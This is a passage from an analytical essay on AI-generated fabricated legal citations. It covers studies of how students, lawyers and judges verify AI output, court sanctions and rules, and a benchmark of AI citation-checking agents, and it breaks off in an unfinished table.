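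Most importantly, the count covers only the errors left after the students' edits. The students caught half of the hallucinations if o1-preview gave them 22, but 90% if it gave them 110. Measuring the share they caught would require counting the hallucinations in the AI's answers before students edited them, perhaps from saved chat logs. The registry entry, which the researchers filed more than six weeks after the trial ended, does not list hallucinations as an outcome.

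*New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) quotes Michigan law professor J.J. Prescott, one of the researchers, as saying that "by and large you're not any worse off using AI as a tool." The grades support that, but graders average many qualities, while a court may sanction a lawyer for one invented case in an otherwise excellent brief.

The time savings also depend on how much the students checked. Suppose a document with 15 citations takes three hours to write without AI, and a student using o1-preview checks none of them. The largest saving with that tool, 28%, would be about 50 minutes, and the smallest among the five assignments that got faster, 12%, would be about 22 minutes. Checking that each citation exists, at one minute each, would reduce those savings to about 35 and 7 minutes. Checking that each source supports the point it is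 cited for, at five minutes each, would take 75 minutes, more than either saving.

Schwarcz acknowledges this problem in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026). He writes that in many contexts lawyers, especially highly skilled ones, have taken longer to review and correct AI work than to do it themselves, or have ended up with something worse. He argues that the newer tools have begun to change this. Students in his trial did work faster, but the trial does not show how much faster they would be if they all had to verify every source.

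### Revising a good memo with AI

A Minnesota trial published in April 2026 is somewhat relevant to how tired people review AI output under time pressure. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that about 100 students completed four tasks. They summarized a package of legal materials in a memo, answered questions on the materials, applied them to a set of facts in a second memo, and revised that second memo. Only one of the two groups had AI for the first task. Nobody had it for the next two, and everybody had it for the revision.

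Students who had used AI at the start also did better on the middle tasks, which is evidence against the worry that early AI use stops people from understanding the law. In the revision, weaker memos improved but stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz, a coauthor, told Law360 that fatigue and time pressure may have affected the revisions, and advised limiting AI use under tight deadlines.

The decline may have come from good writers accepting AI changes they should have rejected. But some of it could be regression to the mean. A memo that scores high partly because of a lucky day or a generous grader will tend to score lower the next time, even if its quality hasn't changed, and a memo with an unlucky low score will tend to rise. Everyone in the trial revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the pattern the AI caused.

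### Students who had been taught to verify

If people miss fabricated citations because they don't know about the risk, teaching them to verify should solve much of the problem. *Borderline disaster* (Alimardani, 2025) examined work by law students at the University of Wollongong in Australia who had practiced verifying AI output in class and received feedback. The students then wrote a government policy submission on autonomous vehicles. They could use AI if they supported its claims with credible sources and described how they had used it.

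A notable portion of the students handed in fabricated or inaccurate material from AI. In *The Siren's Song of GenAI*, an LSJ article for Australian lawyers, Alimardani writes that completely invented sources were rare. More often, students cited a real source for something it did not say, an error that checking whether the source exists would not catch. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas, but the source made that estimate for shared self-driving taxis combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

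Alimardani calls his explanation "verification drift." He suggests that people begin cautiously but gradually come to think checking is unnecessary, because the AI's output sounds confident and is mostly accurate. This is plausible, but finished assignments can't show whether a student's caution faded or the student never intended to check. A researcher could test the idea by recording people's searches as they work. If drift is real, people should check early citations more often than later ones, even when the citations are in random order.

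The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced errors. Only 28 of the 72 students in the course agreed to take part, and those with more to hide may have declined. The study does show that some people submit unverified AI material soon after practicing verification, as the *Wadsworth* drafter did.

Alimardani's experience as a reader may be more relevant to judges. He at first overlooked several plausible errors and found them only after spending hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source. According to the University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale*, he suspects that many other teachers have missed such errors. He knew that students had used AI and was studying its mistakes, while a judge reading a brief may not know that AI was used or be looking for its mistakes.

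Students may behave differently when checking is their main task rather than an added instruction. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes chemistry students who had to verify AI-generated references. They compared records across databases and read abstracts, and often reported spending more than an hour checking references and fitting the AI material into their own writing. A lawyer finishing a brief is more like the Wollongong students, because checking is secondary to writing the brief.

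The work needed to fix an error may also discourage people from finding it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labeling task. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when each correction took extra effort, and those with favorable views of AI were also less likely to correct errors. Few of these people would have had a lawyer's training or a professional license at risk. But correcting an invented case also takes effort, since the lawyer may have to find a new authority or remove the argument from the brief.

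### Why judges resist risk scores

Research on judges and computer-generated risk scores seems to point the other way. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed studies of tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges use the scores when deciding on bail, sentences or parole. Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine factors.

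The review found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. Judges often overrode them, and one study found a tool's influence declined over time. The first field trial to give judges scores at random covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no score. In a laboratory study, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases.

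A judge would often have reached the same result without the score, so agreement in 70% of cases doesn't mean the score changed 70% of the decisions. A study of 62 judges found that some improved on the algorithm's recommendations while others did worse, so frequent overriding doesn't mean that judges are good at spotting a tool's mistakes. The judges who did worse were too ready to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct.

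These findings probably don't carry over to AI-drafted text. A judge deciding on bail usually has an opinion about the defendant and can disagree with the score without doing any research. Few judges know whether page 1339 of a reporter contains a case called *Varghese*, so they have to search for it before rejecting the citation. The score is also labeled as the output of a tool, whereas the judge in *Payne* received AI text in a proposed order from a prosecutor.

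Fabricated citations also differ from errors in risk scores because a cited case either exists or doesn't, whereas a defendant with a low risk score may commit a crime without the score having been wrong. A 10% risk means that one in ten such defendants will. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk scores partly because researchers can compare predictions with outcomes, and they left out studies of AI that drafts documents. Their review is good evidence that judges do not defer to every machine, but it provides little evidence about whether judges look up citations.

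### What students, lawyers and judges report

Surveys can reach more people than experiments, but they rely on people's own accounts of their checking. The 2026 survey of Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* is the most direct, because students reported how often they compared AI citations with a legal database. The ten-question online form drew 380 anonymous responses from students at several types of law school. The researchers used a convenience sample, surveying students they could reach, so the percentages may not hold for Indian law students in general.

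About 53% of the students said they cross-checked AI output only "sometimes." Nearly 82% knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court could be punished as contempt, but 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Most of the percentages correspond to round numbers of students, such as 200, 270 and 310. Raw answers would be unlikely to produce so many round numbers, which suggests that the percentages are approximate.

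Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among the 80 students who said they had never encountered one. The paper suggests that a bad experience makes students more careful, but notes that a survey taken at one moment cannot establish this. The cause could also run the other way, because students who never look up citations will rarely discover a fake one. Some of the 80 may therefore have already submitted a fabricated citation without knowing it.

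People also tend to overstate how often they do what they know they should. Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to look good, but respondents may still misremember what they did or define checking too loosely. In *Lacey*, three lawyers swore, perhaps quite sincerely, that they had reviewed every citation, and submitted lists that shared the same mistakes.

Even an honest answer about how often a lawyer checks citations can mislead. A lawyer who looks up 80% of citations could fairly say they "usually" check. If a brief contains two fake citations and the lawyer chooses which citations to check at random, they will miss at least one fake 36% of the time.

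The surveys of practicing lawyers cited in *From Process to Evidence* mostly concern adoption, and the following figures do not measure how often lawyers look up cases. In one survey, the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. A later survey found that about 40% of organizations used it in 2026. Nearly half of the law firm respondents reported no AI policy, and most had received no training in generative AI.

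Some comparisons between surveys are also shaky. The paper contrasts a 2024 survey by the Lawyers Trust Fund of Illinois, in which 90% of Illinois legal aid professionals reported little or no AI use, with a figure from Everlaw of 74% using AI a year later. A jump that large probably reflects some real growth, but the two groups may not be comparable, and Everlaw sells legal software, so it has an interest in showing that its customers are adopting AI.

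The paper cites a survey that Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent to a random sample of federal judges in 2026. Of the 112 who answered, more than 60% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% used AI for legal research. Random selection makes this a better sample than the Indian one, but judges chose whether to reply, and those interested in AI may have been more willing. With 112 answers, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine points. The figures don't show what judges verify or how often they unknowingly review text that clerks or lawyers produced with AI.

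### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants fabricated citations in a draft and counts how many lawyers, clerks or judges find them. Researchers could recruit practicing litigators, give each one a Westlaw account and a brief with 30 citations, including one to a nonexistent case, and ask for a version ready to file by a deadline. The brief should contain only one fake, because a lawyer who finds one will become suspicious of everything else in it. The instructions should not mention fabricated citations, since that would also make lawyers suspicious.

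The researchers would then vary the conditions at random. Some lawyers would have two hours and others six. Some would learn that an AI tool had written the draft, while others would believe that it came from a respected colleague. If time pressure is the main cause, the two-hour group should miss many more fakes. If misplaced trust in other people matters more, the colleague's name should make the larger difference. The test would be most informative if the software recorded every search, because lawyers can miss the same fake in different ways:

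| What the lawyer did | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Looked up almost nothing | Checking seemed too costly or unnecessary |
| Looked up some cases but not the fake | The lawyer trusted citations that looked familiar or well formed |
| Searched for the fake, found nothing and kept it | The lawyer explained away the failed search, as Schwartz did |
| Found a different case at that citation and kept the fake | The lawyer did not compare the name with the result |

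The brief should also include a few real cases that are hard to find in free databases, so that the study can measure how often lawyers reject correct citations as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues built 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted citation errors to test AI systems. Researchers could put some of those excerpts back into full-length briefs and compare how well people and software catch the same errors. A version for law clerks could replace the brief with a proposed order and ask them to prepare it for the judge's signature.

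If 80% of lawyers with plenty of time find the fake citation and 60% of hurried lawyers do, a study with 82 lawyers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 164 is manageable, and not many more than the number of students in the 2024 trial. Detecting a smaller gap, between 80% and 70%, would take about 294 in each group. Lawyers' time is expensive, though, and those who volunteer may be more careful than those who don't.

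Participants who know they are in a study would probably also check more than they do at work, so the results would overstate how much lawyers normally check. A law firm could get more realistic results by testing its own staff, much as companies send employees fake phishing emails. With the staff's general consent, someone would insert a nonexistent case into an occasional internal draft and record who removed it. A colleague who knew about the test would have to remove any remaining fake before the firm filed the document.

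## Whether penalties, court rules and checking software reduce the errors

Some judges have raised the penalties for fabricated citations, several courts have written rules about AI, and researchers and companies have built software that checks citations. Nobody appears to have compared filings made with and without any of these remedies, so the evidence that they work is mostly indirect.

### From fines to suspension

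Until mid-2025, a lawyer who filed invented cases and admitted it usually paid a small fine. Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama departed from that practice in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). The fines she cited from earlier cases ranged from $500 to $5,000.

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing the former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025, lawyers from Butler Snow, a large firm, filed two defense motions about the exchange of evidence before trial. Both sides agreed that Johnson had to be deposed, and one motion concerned only the date. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points. He added the results to his colleague's drafts without looking them up, and all five citations were false.

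The colleague, William Cranford, fixed the grammar and filed both motions under his own signature. One draft had come back with the new citations marked as changes, but he told the judge he did not typically check citations his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, reviewed one motion and let his name appear on both. He assumed other people verified the citations. The three lawyers had good research databases, and since June 2023 their firm had required written permission to use AI and a full check of its results.

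Johnson's lawyers reported the false citations on May 15. Manasco searched for the cases herself and issued an order to show cause the next day. Three hours later, Lunsford asked to be excused from the hearing.

Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them send her order to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm. She imposed no fine. She released the firm because it had taken reasonable precautions, and she decided not to suspend the lawyers after the firm commissioned an outside review of their Alabama federal filings since April 2023.

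Butler Snow asked for leniency partly because real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck." She thought a lighter penalty would encourage lawyers to skip checking citations whenever they already felt sure of the law. Her reasoning is a good answer to the Indian High Court that let an order stand because the order's legal principles were right, at least when a court is disciplining a lawyer rather than deciding who wins.

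Some penalties in early 2026 went further, as UIC Law Library describes:

| Case | Court | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Sixth Circuit | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's legal fees and double costs |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | District of Oregon | Claims dismissed permanently, a $15,500 fine, and more than $94,000 in fees split among the lawyers |
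| *Rivera v. Triad Properties* | Northern District of Alabama | Three-month suspension from that court, removal of the lawyer and firm from the case, more than $47,000 in fees |
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* | Southern District of Alabama | More than $55,000 in fees, and a recommendation that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice |

These are the severe cases. Most American lawyers in Charlotin's database have apparently not faced the kind of penalty Manasco thought necessary.

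### Why rising counts don't show that deterrence failed

Judge Manasco reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite." A federal court in Indiana had already written in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct" (quoted in Liu et al.). The rise in cases seems to support both judges. UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first quarter of 2026, about 2.4 times the quarterly average for 2025.

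But these totals leave out every lawyer who read about *Mata* and then looked up every case.

Penalties could also be reducing the error rate while the total number of errors rises. Suppose lawyers use AI to draft 100,000 filings in one year, and 1% are filed with a fake citation, which makes 1,000 bad filings. The next year they draft 400,000, and fear of sanctions cuts the share to 0.5%. That makes 2,000 bad filings, but without the penalties there would have been 4,000. Harsher penalties may also increase the number of recorded cases, because judges are more likely to write an opinion when they remove a lawyer from a case than when they give a quiet warning.

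*Rivera* came from the same federal district as *Johnson*, eight months later. The *Johnson* order did not stop everyone there, but one case is not enough to tell whether it stopped most people.

Lawyers caught more than once seem to offer a better test of penalties, because they have at least had a personal warning. UIC Law Library mentions two lawyers with AI errors in three federal district courts, including in their defense of Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, against a defamation suit. But a fabricated citation is evidence against penalties only if the lawyer filed it after being penalized. The lawyer in Pfefferkorn's sample with four cases in 30 days may have filed all of the documents before any judge had ruled on the first.

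A study of whether penalties prevent repeat errors should compare penalized lawyers with lawyers who made the same mistake and received a lighter penalty. Comparing them with the average lawyer would be misleading, because someone who has already filed invented cases is more likely than the average lawyer to file them in the future, whatever the judge does.

Researchers could test whether harsher penalties prevent repeat errors by comparing lawyers caught by lenient judges with those caught by severe ones, checking everything both groups file afterward. Federal courts commonly assign cases to judges at random, so which kind of judge a lawyer faces is partly luck. If 5% of lawyers reoffend after a lenient judge and 2.5% after a severe one, the study would need about 900 lawyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Charlotin's whole database had only 587 entries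 for American lawyers in October 2026.

Testing whether penalties deter other lawyers would take even more data. A researcher would compare random samples of motions from courts that had become stricter and courts that had not. If strictness cut the share of motions with a fake citation from 0.2% to 0.1%, detecting the change would take about 23,500 motions from each group. Checking that every citation exists would take nearly 12,000 hours, assuming 15 citations per motion and one minute per citation.

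The federal judiciary could not run either study from its present records. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) said in a letter to Senator Grassley that it collects data on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases. It knew of AI incidents "anecdotally" and did not track them nationally.

Size alone may also not make a penalty effective. Cranford did not know that his supervisor had used ChatGPT, so a heavier fine for careless AI use would have given him little reason to look up the cases. Manasco's order might influence lawyers in his position because she punished him and Lunsford as well as the supervisor, which shows that trusting a supervisor's citations can get a lawyer removed from a case.

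### Rules that mention AI

Most court rules on AI are either disclosure rules, which make filers state whether they used AI, or certification rules, which make them vouch for what they filed. By early 2026, several of Florida's judicial circuits had each adopted both kinds. On May 28, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced these local requirements with one statewide rule in *In re Amendments* (2026).

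Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court has represented that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." The rule covers both lawyers and people representing themselves. It allows penalties from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after notice and a chance to respond. The Florida Supreme Court also barred local courts from requiring disclosure of AI use or additional certifications.

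The new clause on authorities is stricter than the one beside it, under which signers vouch for the grounds of a document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief." The new clause has no such limit, so as written, an honest belief that a case exists is no defense, although a judge may still choose not to impose a sanction. The meaning of "accurately cited" is less clear. The phrase surely rules out a wrong volume number, but a court will have to decide whether it also rules out citing a real case for a point the case does not support.

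*Johnson* provides the best argument for a special rule. Rule 11 exempts discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence, and both Butler Snow motions were discovery motions. Manasco found that the separate discovery rules gave her no basis for punishing false statements of law, and Alabama's ethics rule on candor forbids only knowing falsehoods. So she had to rely on the court's inherent power, which required her to find conduct equivalent to bad faith. A somewhat less careless lawyer might have escaped punishment. Florida's clause has no exception for discovery motions.

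A specific rule may also help pro se litigants, who could read "warranted by existing law" without realizing they need to look up each case.

Opponents reply that lawyers already have this duty, and that those who ignore it will ignore a new rule too. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but decided against it. Two years later, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court disciplined a lawyer over invented cases without such a rule. The Administrative Office took a similar view in its letter, pointing to Rule 11, the contempt power and referrals to state bars. It reported that the committees for the civil, criminal, appellate and bankruptcy rules had no pending proposals on AI.

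The sanctions cases suggest that requiring lawyers to disclose AI use is less effective than requiring them to certify that the authorities exist. Under a disclosure rule, Cranford could have truthfully stated that he knew of no AI in either motion, and so could the K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey*. A certification rule at least directs the signer to check the authorities. But lawyers can still sign without checking, as LoDuca did in *Mata* when he signed his filing under penalty of perjury without looking up a single case.

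A court could instead ask for something that is hard to produce without finding the case, as Judge Wingate's chambers now does by printing every cited decision. A link to a legal database would be safer than a copy from the filer, because AI can fabricate the copy too, as ChatGPT did for Schwartz.

No one has yet measured whether penalties, court rules or checking software reduce the errors. Florida's change would be fairly easy to study, because one rule took effect across the state on a known date. A researcher could sample motions filed before and after June 15, both in Florida and in a state whose rules stayed the same.

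### Guidance for judges

Federal judges and their staff received their own interim guidance on July 31, 2025. According to the Administrative Office, it cautions them against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that they independently verify everything AI produces, and reminds them that they remain accountable for the work. It also suggests that courts define which tasks staff may use AI for. The recommendations are not binding. They came a month after Judge Neals's *CorMedix* opinion and 11 days after Wingate's restraining order, so neither episode shows whether they work.

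The US judiciary was still preparing permanent guidance on AI in September 2026. Judge Sidney Thomas, who heads its AI task force, said the group had identified more than 60 issues, prepared 30 recommendations and expected to present further work within the next year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

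A Texas federal judge told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy on AI use (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). A consultant at the National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that specifically required judges to train in using AI. Differences between the federal districts' policies could be useful to researchers if the districts published those policies and kept records of errors.

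### How an automatic checker works

A simple checker, such as CourtListener's lookup tool, does only the existence check. The system that Liu and colleagues built also tries to do the support check. It is an agent, meaning a language model that can run searches and choose its next step from the results. Given an excerpt from a brief, it works like this:

1. It lists every case citation, quotation and claim about a decision, and marks each as pending.
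2. It looks up a citation in CourtListener and compares the case name with the result.
3. If nothing matches, it can search CourtListener by keyword or search the web.
4. If it finds the opinion, it searches the text for the quoted words and for passages that bear on the claim.
5. After each action it updates its list, marking items as correct or hallucinated, and decides what to look at next. It must stop after 30 actions.

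The running list matters because the model needs a record of what it has already settled. Another design the team tried lost track of its decisions during long searches.

### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short excerpts to test such systems. They took 1,000 from federal appeals briefs filed before chatbots and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were the AI-written case holdings from *Large Legal Fictions*, most of which were wrong. In all, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contained an error.

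The researchers altered the briefs differently for each type of error. They made nonexistent cases by combining random numbers with a reporter that does not exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183." They created mismatches by swapping in the name or number of another real case. They moved pincites to an earlier page of the same opinion, replaced a word or two of a quotation with synonyms, and had a model rewrite the description of a holding to make the description wrong.

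They ran five models in their own system on 390 of the excerpts. They also tested Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model, in Claude Code, the company's own agent software. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flagged, precision is the share of its flags that were real errors, and F1 combines the two:

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
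| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% |

The paper's abstract gives only GPT-5's recall and F1, but anyone can work out the precision from those. Since F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

precision = (F1 × recall) ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408

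GPT-5 found most of the errors, but about 59% of its flags were false alarms. Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. Searching helped, since GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors when it judged the excerpts without tools.

The results by type of error show where the two best systems differ:

| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
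| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and number don't match | 100% | 83.8% |
| False quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Pincites were hard partly because about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

GPT-5's perfect score on nonexistent cases deserves some caution. Judging from the percentages, the test included only 31 of them, so a checker that found every one could still miss up to about 9% in general. They were also easy to detect because they cited reporters that do not exist, whereas fabricated citations in actual filings usually name a real reporter. *Varghese* named a real reporter, but the page it cited belonged to another case. That makes it similar to the test's mismatched citations, all of which GPT-5 also found.

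A bigger gap in the test is that it included no fake citations with invented Westlaw numbers. CourtListener fails to find many real cases with Westlaw numbers, so the researchers did not alter citations that it could not find. Four of the five false citations in *Johnson* had Westlaw numbers.

The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 actions per excerpt and reached its limit of 30 on nearly three in ten. Reaching the limit accounted for 36.7% of the missed errors the team analyzed. GPT-5 often repeated a search that had already failed. An average brief in the collection has 87 citations, so at roughly four and a half actions per citation, checking it would take nearly 400 actions.

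On the other hand, the agent found more than ten lawyers' mistakes in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which would probably do better, but nobody appears to have published their scores on this test.

### False alarms when errors are rare

About one in four citations in the benchmark was wrong. The share should be much lower in real briefs, which would reduce a checker's precision because it would have more correct citations to flag by mistake.

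The benchmark figures imply about 40 false alarms from GPT-5 for every 100 correct citations, and about six from Opus 4.8. (This treats each flag as one citation, although a single citation can attract several.) If those rates held in ordinary briefs, 1,000 citations would produce these results:

| Citations that are wrong | GPT-5: real errors flagged | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Opus 4.8: precision |
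|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 (as in the test) | 208 | 301 | 41% | 76% |
| 50 | 42 | 380 | 10% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 396 | 2% | 9% |
| 1 | about 1 | 399 | 0.2% | 1% |

If ten in 1,000 citations are wrong, a person using GPT-5 would have to go through about 48 flags to find each real error. This could still save time, because reviewing all 404 flags at five minutes each would take 34 hours, while checking all 1,000 citations for support would take 83. But few people would examine the forty-eighth flag as carefully as the first, and experiments in which people look for rare targets suggest that they would grow more likely to dismiss it.

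Software that only checks whether cases exist should raise far fewer false alarms. Most would come from real cases that are missing from the database. The test included 132 such cases, of which GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources, sometimes by finding another opinion that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided. If one citation in ten is missing from the database, a 30-citation brief would have three such cases, and GPT-5 would wrongly flag about one, which a lawyer with a Westlaw account could check in a minute.

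### Who can pay for the database

Many of the people who most need checking software don't have the account it requires. Liu and colleagues note that commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search, and that the federal courts' records system charges by the page. They argue that free access to all opinions, with official page numbers, would help both the software and people without lawyers.

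The researchers point to Canada, where a nonprofit called CanLII publishes judgments from all Canadian courts for free. One Canadian tribunal described checking a case as "a simple search on CanLII." Yet Canadian decision-makers had flagged fictitious citations in at least 111 decisions by 2026, so evidently not everyone checks that a case exists, even when they can do so for free. CanLII also did not allow AI agents to search it when the researchers wrote, so it could not support a free automatic checker.

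### Screening by courts

In their post on the research, Liu and colleagues suggest courts run checking software on documents at or before filing. Los Angeles County already works with Stanford on AI tools that screen default judgment requests for defects. Thomas said the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents, but only for compliance with local procedural and technical rules. No court appears to have announced that it screens every filing for invented cases. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit had to verify the citations one by one.

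ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* describes a judge who, with her clerks, uses AI to check orders for hallucinated cases before sending them out.

False alarms would be a serious problem for a court that relied on a free database. Suppose the court screens 1,000 briefs with 30 citations each, the database lacks a tenth of the cited decisions, and the software wrongly flags a quarter of those. That makes 750 false flags, or 2.5% of all citations. If they fall at random, more than half of the briefs would have at least one, so it would be unwise to treat a flag as an accusation. Clearing the flags would take clerks 125 hours at ten minutes each. A court could reduce the work by using a commercial database, or by asking filers for a copy of any decision that the software can't find.

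### Trusting the checker

Checking software can also give wrong results because its database contains errors. Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order in *Mata*, and according to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis at first imported the opinion's full text, with working links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. Both services have occasionally linked a fake case's citation to the real case at that citation, so a working link does not prove that a cited case is real. They now attach warnings to decisions that discuss suspected fakes.

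The larger risk is that lawyers will trust the checker as they trusted the drafting tool. If the checker gives no warnings about a brief, a tired lawyer could become less attentive, as the students inspecting circuit boards apparently did when they worked with the reliable robot.

Whether the software helps depends on how carefully the lawyer would have read the cases without it. Suppose 100 briefs each misrepresent one case. A careful lawyer who reads the opinions might miss ten of the errors. If that lawyer relies only on a checker as good as Opus 4.8, about 34 will get through. If the lawyer uses the checker and still reads the opinions just as carefully, only about three will. If the lawyer would have read none of the opinions, the checker cuts the errors that get through from 100 to about 34.

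The lawyers who signed the filings in *Mata*, *Wadsworth* and *Johnson* had looked up none of the invented cases. Even a simple checker would probably have listed the citations it could not match. It is harder to say what the lawyers would have done with that list, because Schwartz ignored one from opposing counsel.

A company that sells citation-checking software could test whether it reduces errors by turning it on for a random half of its customers and comparing the number of errors in the two groups' court filings.

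## What invented citations imply about errors that are harder to check

A reviewer can miss an error by never opening the source, or by reading it and failing to see the problem. When an invented case reaches a court, it is nearly always because nobody tried to open the source. Anyone who searches for the case finds nothing or a different case, and needs no legal skill to notice. Schwartz is an unusual exception because he searched for *Varghese*, found nothing, and kept the citation anyway.

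Someone can read a real case and still miss that it was cited for a slightly wrong point. One brief in the Princeton collection cited *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* on when people can bring civil rights suits against members of the US Parole Commission. The correct point involved commissioners acting under a District of Columbia statute, the Revitalization Act. To create a test item, Liu and colleagues replaced the statute with the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A tired reader could open *Fletcher*, see that it concerns the Parole Commission and civil rights suits, and miss the error.

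An invented case in a filing means that nobody confirmed the case exists or read it to see whether it supports the brief's claim. But a brief with no invented cases may have been checked only for whether its cases exist, perhaps by software.

A reviewer catches an error only by opening the source (probability *c*) and then recognizing the error (probability *d*), so the error survives with probability 1 − *c* × *d*. Suppose *c* is 80%. For invented cases, *d* is close to 100%, so about 20% survive. If *d* is 60% for subtle misstatements, 52% survive. Court records of invented cases provide information about how often reviewers open sources, but almost no information about how often they recognize subtle errors when they do.

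### Are the recorded errors changing?

If lawyers had learned to look up every case but not to read it, invented cases should be giving way to false quotations and misrepresented authorities. Charlotin records the kinds of error in each decision, and one decision can have several. The table compares two runs of consecutive entries from 2025 with a total for the whole database from *Commit or Abstain?*

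| Entries | Something fabricated | False quotation | Misrepresented authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May to 1 June 2025 (29 entries) | 25 (86%) | 3 (10%) | 10 (34%) |
| The 19 of those with detailed error fields | 16 (84%) | 3 (16%) | 8 (42%) |
| 4 to 18 November 2025 (50 entries) | 41 (82%) | 16 (32%) | 21 (42%) |
| Whole database, October 2026 (2,203 entries) | – | – | 933 (42%) |

(The 41 fabrications in November include one invented statute and one fabricated exhibit or submission. The other 39 entries list invented case law.)

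The share of entries with false quotations tripled to 32%, but better record-keeping may explain much of the increase. Ten of the earlier entries describe the problem in only a few words, such as "Fabricated citations," and could easily have left out a false quotation. Among the 19 detailed entries, the share was 16%, and with samples this small, the difference between 16% and 32% could be chance.

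Misrepresented authority shows no clear trend, appearing in 42% of the detailed entries from spring 2025, of those from November and of the whole database. The share could still have shifted moderately. Of the 2,203 entries, 1,264 date from 2026, so if the share before 2026 was 35%, the share in 2026 would be about 48%. But invented material was still present in more than four-fifths of the entries in both 2025 samples. The mixture of invention and misrepresentation is not new, as Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

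In the November sample, misrepresented authority appears in 14 of the 24 entries involving lawyers and 7 of the 24 involving pro se litigants. Judges may read lawyers' citations more closely, or lawyers may make more detailed claims about the cases they cite. With so few entries, the gap could also be due to chance.

### Why courts notice misrepresentation less

A judge who reads a cited case and finds that it doesn't support the brief may still not suspect AI, because lawyers have always described cases in ways that favor their clients. The judge can answer an overstatement by writing that the cited case differs from the current one and ruling the other way. That decision would not mention hallucinated material, so it would not qualify for Charlotin's database, and a search for phrases such as "fabricated cases" would probably miss it.

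Of the 21 November entries with misrepresented authority, 17 also list something fabricated. One possible explanation is that an invented case prompts the judge to read the rest of the brief more carefully, as *Booth* did for the special master in *Lacey*. Another is that careless AI drafting produces several kinds of error together.

Judges sometimes catch the subtler errors by luck. Charlotin reports that in the Israeli case *Vechtel v. Gershoni*, the plaintiffs attributed a quotation to one of the judge's own earlier judgments. She checked and found that the judgment neither contained the quotation nor addressed the legal question.

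### How accurate were citations before AI?

Without a baseline, it is hard to say how much of this is new. Liu and colleagues provide a small part of one, because their checker flagged real mistakes in federal appeals briefs from 2012 to 2021. They list 17:

| Type of slip | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
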